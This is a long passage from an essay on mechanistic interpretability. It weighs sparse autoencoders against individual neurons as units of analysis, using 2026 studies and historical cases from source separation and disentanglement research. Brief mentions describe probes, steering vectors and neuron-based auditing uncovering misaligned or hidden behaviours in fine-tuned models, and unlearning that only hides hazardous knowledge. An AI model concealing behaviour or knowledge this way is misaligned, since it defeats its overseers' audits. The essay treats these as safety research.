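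A more specific objection is that researchers will pursue better metrics at the expense of understanding. On this view, interpretability researchers should ask both whether they have learned something true about a model and whether they have improved some result, but only the second is easy to measure. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and success is judged against simpler methods that don't require it. Research then survives if it beats those methods, even if it explains nothing. A critic who made this case in 2026 used NLAs as the example. They do not reveal a mechanism, and they may also fail as a safety tool if the verbalizer makes up the thoughts it is supposed to detect.

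Nanda and colleagues argue that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by having researchers find a goal that others have hidden in a model, or make a surprising prediction and check it. They require comparison with baselines mainly for new methods. A claim about how a model works has to yield correct predictions, but it need not outperform a baseline. This answers the objection in principle, but what researchers do in practice depends on what employers and reviewers reward. The example of NLAs is also less damaging than the critic suggests, because the researchers did not rely on the explanations alone in their audits but found the faulty training data as well.

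A longer-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, who left it out of a 2021 agenda for machine-learning safety, considers the whole programme a poor bet. The critic thinks the disappointing outcome was foreseeable and that the approach dominated for years because the community deferred too much to a few admired researchers.

The results on practical tasks support part of this. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field has invested too much in SAEs. But the methods that beat SAEs also work on a model's internals. A linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly from activations, and a steering vector uncovered misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed. Neither method requires a list of all the model's features, or a proof that such a list is unique. These results suggest that theorists and experimenters were both wrong to expect that a general decomposition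 would soon be the best tool for most tasks.

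## Neurons as a test of the assumptions behind the theorems

Recovery theorems for SAEs assume that each activation mixes a few features from a large set, usually with more features than dimensions, and that researchers have to unmix them. In 2026, several groups returned to the individual neurons of language models and asked whether unmixing is necessary. If most neurons already have a single function, researchers can study them without a dictionary, and the problem that the theorems solve doesn't arise there.

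### Why a network's own axes may be special

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP blocks, which take a vector *x* from the residual stream, compute a long list of activations from it, and write the result back. In the gated design that most current models use, neuron *i* computes the activation *a_i*, and the block adds up the contributions of all neurons:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i w_i .$$

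The vectors *g_i*, *u_i* and *w_i* are weights, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often treat these two "poles" as separate features. The output formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with activations as the code and the vectors *w_i* as the directions, so an MLP block already has a dictionary, though it may be a bad one.

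The nonlinearity is a reason to take the neurons seriously as a dictionary, because rotating the axes before applying it changes the result, unlike in the residual stream. Suppose two neurons have the values (3, 1) before ReLU, which leaves them unchanged. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same point has the values (2.83, −1.41). ReLU sets the second value to zero, and turning the axes back gives (2, 2) instead of (3, 1).

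*Contravariance Theory* (2026) turns this into a theorem about two networks whose activations are related by a linear map and a shift. If the activations are related this way at two successive layers, and the task is hard enough to require the nonlinearity on every axis, then the networks' individual axes must match at the earlier layer.

Special axes need not carry one concept each, as *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that they do under stronger conditions. If activations are non-negative and training finds the best solution with the least total activity, then

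$$h(z) = D P z ,$$

where *z* lists the hidden variables behind the data, *P* reorders them and *D* rescales each by a positive number. Each neuron then encodes exactly one variable. But the theorem assumes exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, which the superposition hypothesis denies, and gated neurons can be negative. Theory explains why neurons could be the right parts, and only observation of real networks can show whether they are.

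### Circuits of a hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take "are" and "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to estimate each neuron's influence on the choice of verb, kept the most influential neurons as the circuit, and set all others to their average values. They tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

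About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing only those neurons almost eliminated it. About 100 were enough to control the behaviour. SAE features gave circuits of similar size and accuracy, but required training a dictionary first. In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

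Neurons had looked worse than SAEs in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices of method. First, researchers had compared SAEs with the coordinates of the MLP's output, where no elementwise nonlinearity favours any axis. Taking the theory of special axes seriously would have led them to use the neurons' own activations from the start. Switching to those activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

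Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, so the result doesn't show that neurons suffice for everything. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons more broadly with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to reproduce what an MLP block does to its input. Across 13 public transcoders, they counted the entries whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" typically accounted for about half or more of all activity in late layers, and for 83% in the largest Gemma model. They were much less common in early layers.

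Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of several sizes, each twice. At about 32,000 entries, 94% of the neuron features reappeared in the second run, compared with about 9% of the other entries. At a million entries, the figures were 91% and 1%. The transcoders could have learned any directions, but they learned neuron directions far more consistently than others. At a million entries, however, slightly more than half of the recurring entries were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate the result when they say that only neuron features recur.

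The other entries are also useful. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder entry and the neuron that best detected each phrase. The text that activated the entry most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons in ordinary models. Keeping only the most active neurons, with a small learned correction, preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did but reconstructed the block's output much worse. Much of a transcoder's advantage in reconstruction therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

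### Rereading the first examples of superposition

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that introduced many researchers to superposition. A car detector fed into several neurons for dogs, and they concluded that the network was storing the car in these unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and his colleagues misread the circuit. When he looked again, no later neuron read that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the right shape for superposition.

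Another famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata's most useful evidence comes from retraining. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, which fitted the idea that the network had run out of neurons. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks mix unrelated features because they lack space, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such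 as cars in general, while a larger model had neurons for particular kinds of car.

For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with related offshoots. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the usual cause of apparent mixtures "recursive generalization". For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its inputs were unrelated.

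These estimates differ greatly from those of 2023. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The models, the tools and the standard of judgement have all changed since then, so the figures do not measure a single trend.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and other researchers have been sceptical. The same news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda also disputes Cammarata's reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Hilton's objection could hold even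 if neurons are clean, because labelling every neuron would not explain how they work together. Cammarata's account of the old circuits is more convincing than his percentages, because anyone can check whether a later neuron reads a given combination.

### Can descriptions predict what neurons do?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed Cammarata's essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In each layer, the researchers kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the language-model loss by 2.9%.

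They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons had activated it and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts, with 95% accuracy.
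- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Models wrote texts from the descriptions that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy. A description such as "Colorado" separates texts about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to only some texts about Colorado. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random networks also did well on automatic scores of this kind. The other two tests are more demanding. A description that recovers most of the damage must capture much of what the rest of the network uses, although the simulation covers only strong activations. Writing a text to set a new activation record for a neuron tests the description on an input that no one used to form it.

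In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum critic testingthewaters (2026) objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour in unusual situations, so the critic asks for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on any of these.

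### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output, whereas past studies mostly judged neurons by the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

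Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against superposition in particular, because a neuron can only add multiples of the fixed vector *w_i*. If it served two features with unrelated effects, it would tend to add both effects whenever it fired with the same sign, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. However, the measured rate depends on the tool that translates output vectors into concepts, and any concept the tool misses makes a neuron appear to contribute fewer concepts than it does.

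They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still distributed across neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret them individually.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a task, using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours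 in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from models seemed only to hide it.

SAEs had also performed worse than trained classifiers. The comparison is more favorable to neurons, which are already part of the model and need neither labels nor a separately trained dictionary, though someone still has to describe them.

### Larger models need more neurons

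In November 2026 a pseudonymous author or group replied to Goodfire with a study of 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary "dense" models and six mixtures of experts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four dense families, the share of neurons fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose:

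| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure also left out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its activations. When the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

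The reply also suggests that routers explain some of the apparent cleanness. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so they may look selective because the router has already sorted the input. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this test on Goodfire's model, whose routing depends much less on which token it is.

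The author's identity matters little for results that others can reproduce on open models. But the study measures sparsity, and a model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if each did one clear job, so the study doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It does show how much work remains even if he is right. The largest Gemma 3 model would need about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers to predict one token. Arora and colleagues needed so few because they studied only how a model chooses between two forms of a verb.

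### Thresholds and the meaning of one concept

The number of jobs a neuron has depends on which activations count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. It has one job if only strong activations count, but several related jobs if weak ones count too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern more generally. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder entries when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable over the whole range.

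Ignoring weak activations is risky because, under the hypothesis being tested, a feature can be spread thinly over a hundred neurons and activate each of them only weakly. Someone who looked only at strong activations could miss such a feature and judge every neuron clean. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues is a good check because setting weak activations to zero would also destroy these features. The loss rose only a little, so weak activations can't carry much that matters for ordinary text. They could still carry something that matters for rare texts, since doubling the loss on one text in 10,000 would raise the average by only about 0.01%.

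Researchers also have to decide what counts as one concept. The neuron for "John" represents two concepts if they classify it by its inputs and one if they classify it by its effect. Cammarata asks whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two, but thinks that little depends on the answer. He thinks it matters more whether there is a reason for things to share a neuron. This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a determined researcher can find some connection between almost any two inputs. Successful predictions about new texts are therefore better evidence than a plausible explanation of texts already seen.

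### A premise that both strategies shared

These results support the objection that theorems may rest on assumptions that real networks don't satisfy. Suppose each neuron in a layer carries one feature, and a researcher trains an SAE there with eight times as many entries as neurons. The recovery theorems remain true, but their model of the data is wrong. The SAE can still return a full dictionary with a low reconstruction error, so the ordinary results wouldn't reveal the mistake. Cammarata found reason to doubt that model of the data by looking at which neurons take input from which, and further proofs would not have led to that observation.

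But researchers who put experiment first had accepted the same premise. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, Bricken and colleagues motivated their SAE by superposition and by analogy with compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse codes. For years afterwards, experimenters improved SAE designs but paid little attention to the neurons they were replacing. Their experiments had also seemed to confirm that neurons were unreadable, with neurons receiving scores such as 0 out of 14.

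Theory could have helped correct the mistake. Elhage and colleagues had explained by 2021 why an elementwise nonlinearity favours a network's own axes, and Arora and colleagues used this explanation to account for their much smaller circuits. Theorists also used identifiability to justify the demand for run-to-run stability. Most SAE and transcoder entries failed to meet that demand while neuron features met it, which also pointed to a problem. The episode is therefore a good reason to test a theorem's model of the network before building on it, but weak evidence that experimenters are better at noticing false premises.

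### What remains unsettled about superposition

Even if there is no superposition in MLP neurons, there may be in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Their output vectors have to overlap, although only some of the neurons are active at once. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, which would probably not be worth correcting. She also notes that a recent parameter decomposition found fewer active components in MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, recovery theorems may still apply to the many SAEs that researchers train on the residual stream. *Partially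 canonical axes in large language model representations* slightly complicates this view because it finds that training gives even the stream's axes a weak special status.

Counting polysemantic neurons cannot settle the matter either. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways besides superposition that a neuron can respond to several things. The network's features may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with neurons, the network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may combine simpler elements without having separate features at all. Recovery theorems that allow more directions than dimensions would be more general than necessary in the first case and based on the wrong model of the data in the other two.

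Nonlinear representation would be a problem for nearly all of this work on dictionaries, since an SAE adds up directions and treats the length of each as its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours when he added it at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together. He optimised the vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble anything the model produces by itself. Still, they show that a language model can respond to a direction in ways that no dictionary of fixed meanings would predict.

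## Earlier fields in which method and theorem came in different orders

Long before anyone trained an SAE, researchers in signal processing, statistics and machine learning tried to split data into hidden parts. Some methods came decades before their proofs, while in other cases the proof came first and nobody used it. These fields are inexact precedents for interpretability, but they give some idea of what a theorem changes.

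### Independent component analysis

In 1982 Hérault, Ans and Jutten were discussing with neuroscientists how the brain tracks a moving joint. Two kinds of nerve fibre carry signals from the muscle, each mixing position and speed in different proportions. According to Jutten (2024) in *Separation of sources*, they wondered how to recover position and speed from the two mixtures without knowing the proportions.

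Their answer was to look for two outputs that are statistically independent. The algorithm they presented in 1985 adjusts each unmixing weight *b_ij* by

$$\Delta b_{ij} = \mu\, g(y_i)\, h(y_j),$$

where *y_i* and *y_j* are two of the current outputs, μ is a small step size, and *g* and *h* are odd nonlinear functions, such as a cube. The weights settle when the product averages zero, which is roughly what independence requires. A plain product of the outputs would only remove their correlation. It would also change *b_ij* and *b_ji* by the same amount, which makes no sense if the mixing is not symmetric. In 1985 the three researchers could not prove that the solution was unique or that the algorithm would converge.

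The mathematics they needed to prove uniqueness was already 32 years old. In 1953 Darmois proved that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then any variable that contributes to both must be Gaussian. Independent outputs therefore cannot share a non-Gaussian source. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti credit Darmois and Skitovich with proving identifiability in the 1950s, but add that the result became well known only through Comon's work.

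Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined the problem in general terms and gave a polynomial-time algorithm. The data determine the sources up to order and scale if the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing is invertible. Comon had first presented these conditions in 1991.

This gave later researchers a clear target, the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. Several fast algorithms followed, including JADE in 1993 and FastICA in 1999. Researchers could also see from the theory where else to look, because Darmois's result rules out separation only if the sources are Gaussian and their successive values are independent and identically distributed. Gaussian sources with different patterns over time can still be separable, and Jutten lists a second family of methods, developed from 1990 onwards, that rely on this.

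Some good algorithms did not come from the theorem. Bell and Sejnowski derived infomax in 1995 from an idea about how much information a neural network transmits, and Cardoso later showed that it was equivalent to maximum likelihood. Jutten attributes the field's success partly to rigorous foundations and proofs of convergence, but above all to an active research community in France, where about 35 people completed doctorates on the subject between 1991 and 2004.

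The guarantee also mattered less in practice than one might expect. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis: Recent Advances*, notes that the method often works well even when the components are far from independent, so users learn little from testing for independence. He worries more that the algorithms, which start from random points, may stop at a poor solution. He recommends running them repeatedly, resampling the data, or checking whether the same components appear in different people's brains. He also criticizes scientists for often publishing components without any validation. Like SAE researchers now, brain-imaging researchers had no list of true sources and still needed repeated runs nearly two decades after Comon's paper.

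However, a violated assumption can make a method fail. Jutten describes an attempt to measure the concentrations of two ions with electrodes that each respond to both. The concentrations depended on each other, and a method that assumed they were independent failed. A Bayesian method that used chemical knowledge, such as the plausible range of each electrode's parameters, recovered the concentrations well from only 169 samples.

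In audio, guarantees eventually lost much of their importance. Puigt (2025), in *De la rareté au tsunami de données*, a history of source separation, describes how part of the field switched to deep networks in the early 2010s. Public training data also grew, from two sets of studio music in the community's evaluation campaigns in 2008 to 100 in 2018. Engineers who have each instrument on a separate track can train a network on the right answers, so they don't need a theorem about what the mixture determines. Interpretability researchers cannot do the same, because nobody has a language model's components already separated.

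### Nonlinear mixtures

The theorem for linear mixtures encouraged people to try nonlinear ones, where independence turned out to be far too weak to identify the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them.

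One of Jutten's examples needs only two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Describe each point by its distance *r* from the origin and its angle θ instead of its two coordinates. The density becomes

$$p(r, \theta) = \frac{r}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2}\right).$$

The angle θ does not appear on the right-hand side, so it is independent of the distance *r*, although each depends on both original variables. An algorithm that searches for independent outputs could return the distance and the angle and fully meet its objective. Unlike a change of order or scale, this mistake would mislead anyone interpreting the outputs.

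Researchers kept trying to solve the problem by independence alone, though the result should have ended such attempts. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) cites further attempts from 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2018, most of which trained a neural network to make its outputs as independent as possible.

Researchers made progress by asking what additional information would make the answer unique. One option was to restrict the mixing function, for instance to a linear mixture that each sensor then distorts separately, as many real sensors do. Another was to use the sources' structure over time. Harmeling and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2003, and Sprekeler and colleagues proved in 2014 that a closely related one works if every source has a different pattern of correlation over time. This proof came 16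 years after the negative result, and Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner consider it probably the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing.

Hyvärinen and Morioka dropped the requirement that the sources differ. Their method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. To do this well, the network has to learn how each source changes, and under suitable conditions its hidden units recover the sources. Hyvärinen and Morioka first proposed this task as a heuristic and then proved that it worked.

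The general version replaces time with any observed variable *u* that affects the distributions of the sources, such as a class label or the sound that accompanies a video. Given *u*, the sources must be independent. The central condition is that *u* changes their distributions strongly and in enough different ways. For *n* sources, *u* must take at least 2*n* + 1 suitable values, or 21 for ten sources. With unlimited data, the method then recovers each source separately, though the scale of each may be distorted.

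Meanwhile, computer-vision researchers had independently invented very similar training tasks. Their methods greatly improved performance, but they acknowledged that they had no theoretical grounding for them. The 2018 proof explains under what conditions such methods find the underlying variables. The researchers could not have learned from better performance alone that their networks had separated these variables.

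### Sparse coding and compressed sensing

Independence and sparsity can each make a decomposition unique, yet select different decompositions of the same data. For the four equally likely sparse points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a sparsity penalty selects the original axes. Comon's conditions select axes turned by 45 degrees, because the coordinates there are (±0.71, ±0.71) with every combination of signs equally likely, which makes them independent. Both uniqueness proofs are correct, but the four points don't show which assumption fits the process that produced them.

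Seismologists had a physical reason to prefer sparsity. Sound sent into the ground returns as a few echoes from the boundaries between layers of rock, so the signal they want is mostly zeros. In 1973 Claerbout and Muir recommended minimising absolute values instead of squares for erratic seismic data, and in 1979 Taylor, Banks and McCoy used this idea to recover series of isolated echoes. In vision science, Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code on patches of natural photographs in 1996 and obtained small oriented edge detectors, much like those that physiologists had measured in the visual cortex. Neither group had a general recovery theorem, but both could compare their results with independent evidence, such as drill holes or recordings from neurons.

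Algorithms also came before most of the theory. Nelson and colleagues date orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks active entries one at a time, to 1989 and basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the codes' absolute values, to 1994. The restricted isometry condition came later, in 2005. For unknown dictionaries, the popular K-SVD algorithm appeared in 2006, six years before Spielman and colleagues published their proof of exact recovery.

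The theorems of the 2000s did more than justify these algorithms. Candès, Romberg and Tao noticed in a simulation that they could reconstruct a standard medical test image exactly from about 4% of its frequencies. They called the experiment puzzling and set out to explain it. The theory that followed, which Donoho developed in parallel, shows that one can recover a signal with *n* entries, of which only *k* are non-zero, from about

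$$m \approx C\, k \log(n/k)$$

random measurements, where *C* is a modest constant. For a million entries with 10,000 non-zero, *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 46,000. Someone who knew only that sparse methods clean up noisy data would have had little reason to design a device that skips most of its measurements.

In 2007 Lustig, Donoho and Pauly applied compressed sensing to magnetic resonance imaging, where fewer measurements mean less time in the scanner, and US regulators cleared the first commercial versions in 2017. The early theorems assumed uniformly random sampling, but the scanners sample low frequencies more densely because most of the energy in an image lies there. Engineers got the idea of undersampling from the theory and worked out how to do it by experiment.

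This is the best historical case for putting theory first, but its main benefit does not carry over well to SAEs. The designer of a scanner can choose measurements that satisfy the theorem's condition, at least approximately, while a researcher who studies a trained language model has to work with the directions that training produced. Researchers can design the SAE's own dictionary, as the overlap penalty of Nelson and colleagues illustrates, but this does not make the network's features satisfy the condition.

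The uses of learned dictionaries also differ. Puigt mentions compressing signals and removing noise and blur from them. For these tasks, two different dictionaries that produce equally clean pictures are equally good, so practitioners could work for years without worrying about uniqueness. Uniqueness matters much more to interpretability researchers, who want to know what each entry means.

### Disentangled representations

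Research on disentanglement is the closest parallel to work on SAEs. It aims to train a network on unlabelled images so that each number in the network's internal code tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's position, colour or shape. In the late 2010s most methods built on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of random variables and reconstructs the image from them. Researchers added penalties to make these variables independent and reported that the resulting codes were better disentangled.

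Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which appeared at a leading conference in 2019, tested this programme with both a theorem and a large experiment. They proved that for any set of two or more independent factors with a joint density, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one. Such a set is easy to construct. Let *h* convert each factor *z_i* separately into a standard Gaussian, let *R* be a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, and define

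$$f(z) = h^{-1}\big(R\,h(z)\big).$$

Independent Gaussians keep the same distribution when rotated, so *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*. A second model can then produce identical images from the scrambled factors *f*(*z*). A method given only the images cannot distinguish the two models, so its code must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues noted that real images may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, so disentanglement without labels might still work in practice. The theorem shows only that success depends on assumptions about both the method and the data, so researchers should state those assumptions.

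The researchers used experiments to test whether the existing methods happened to have the right assumptions. They ran six methods at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. They could score the results because all the datasets had known factors. The random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also could not find a way to select the good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset.

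The experiment also revealed a flaw in the penalties that the theorem could not have shown. The penalties made the random variables in the code less correlated, but researchers normally use the averages of these variables as the representation, and those averages generally became more correlated as the penalty increased. The team also found no evidence that better disentanglement helped a network learn later tasks from fewer examples.

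The mathematical part was not entirely new. Locatello and colleagues cite a similar result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen from two decades earlier, and describe their own conclusion as perhaps unsurprising. Yet researchers had kept proposing unsupervised methods. I don't think the theorem deserves all the credit for changing this, because anyone attached to a method could reply that real images were not the arbitrary data of the proof, and it was harder to dismiss thousands of unreliable models.

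*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. Many researchers then asked how much extra information is enough, the question that had already revived nonlinear component analysis. In 2020 Locatello and other colleagues proved that pairs of images can suffice if some factors stay the same within each pair, even if nobody knows which ones. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) uses structure such as dependence over time, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes another principle for identifiable representations.

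Methods with guarantees gained ground within this research area but did not displace methods without them in applied machine learning. Most practitioners now start from large pretrained models, whose developers choose training objectives by performance and rarely ask whether the internal code is identifiable. This is reasonable for prediction, because an entangled code can predict just as well, but less reasonable if the goal is to interpret the code. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti consider it futile to interpret the quantities in a model that is not identifiable.

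Nelson and colleagues, who include Locatello, compare the instability of SAEs with these earlier failures. The comparison is fair in that changing the random seed changes the result in both cases. But SAEs also assume sparsity, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them directly.

### The alchemy debate

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers relied on tricks that worked well but nobody understood. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers have almost always built things before theorists understood them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena until a complex one becomes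 important in practice.

His examples are correct as far as they go, but in each case some relevant theory or science also came first:

| LeCun's example | Theory that came later | Knowledge that came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| telescope (1608) | Kepler's account of lenses (1611) | medieval work on optics |
| steam engine (1712) | Carnot's thermodynamics (1824) | 17th-century experiments on air pressure |
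| aeroplane (1903) | Prandtl's wing theory (1918) | Cayley's analysis of lift and drag (1809–10) |
| radio (1890s) | Shannon's information theory (1948) | Maxwell's equations (1865) |
| electronic computer (1940s) | computer science as a discipline | Turing's theory of computation (1936) |

Radio is the weakest of his examples. Hertz looked for radio waves because Maxwell's theory predicted them, and information theory is about a different question, how much a channel can carry. The steam engine fits his argument best, since a century of useful engines preceded thermodynamics. Even there, theory eventually gave engineers a limit they could not have found by tinkering. No engine can convert more than a fraction 1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is about 21%, however good the workmanship.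 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also cites engines and aircraft, but to argue that theory is worth having. Thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft.

LeCun's most relevant example is from his own field, machine learning, which abandoned neural networks for more than ten years although they worked well in many situations. He blames the preference for provable methods. Training was guaranteed to converge for rival methods with convex objectives, but not for neural networks. He compares this preference to looking for lost keys under a street light despite knowing they are somewhere else. His example is a serious warning to anyone who would reject SAEs because they lack a recovery proof. But the missing proofs were not the only obstacle, since neural networks became much more successful once researchers had larger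 datasets and faster processors, and the rival methods were often competitive on the small datasets of the time.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explain that by rigour they mean better experiments more than additional mathematical theory, so LeCun was attacking a demand they had not made. They object to experiments that consist of beating a benchmark or trying things until something works, and want controlled experiments like those physicists run. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agrees that alchemical methods are important and asks for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers can learn from. On this reading, the toy model that explains feature absorption is as good an answer to the complaint as a recovery theorem.

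A blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), defends the person who searches under the streetlight. It argues that starting where one can see and working outwards makes sense if the aim is to understand the terrain rather than to find the keys. That defence suits researchers who study decomposition in toy models, provided they eventually move beyond those models. A comment under the post suggests that practitioners are the ones who stay under the light when they optimise whatever they can measure. This describes rather well the years that SAE researchers spent on reconstruction scores.

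### Selection, feedback and impossibility

These histories cannot show which strategy succeeds more often. LeCun lists inventions that worked and later acquired a theory, and leaves out those that never worked. Alchemists, for example, practiced for centuries and made useful discoveries, but more practice would not have turned lead into gold in their furnaces. The same kind of selection favors theory. People remember Darmois's theorem in this context because Comon and others found a use for it, and nobody counts the theorems about hidden sources that never helped anyone. The four fields discussed here are also a selection, since each eventually produced a theorem worth discussing.

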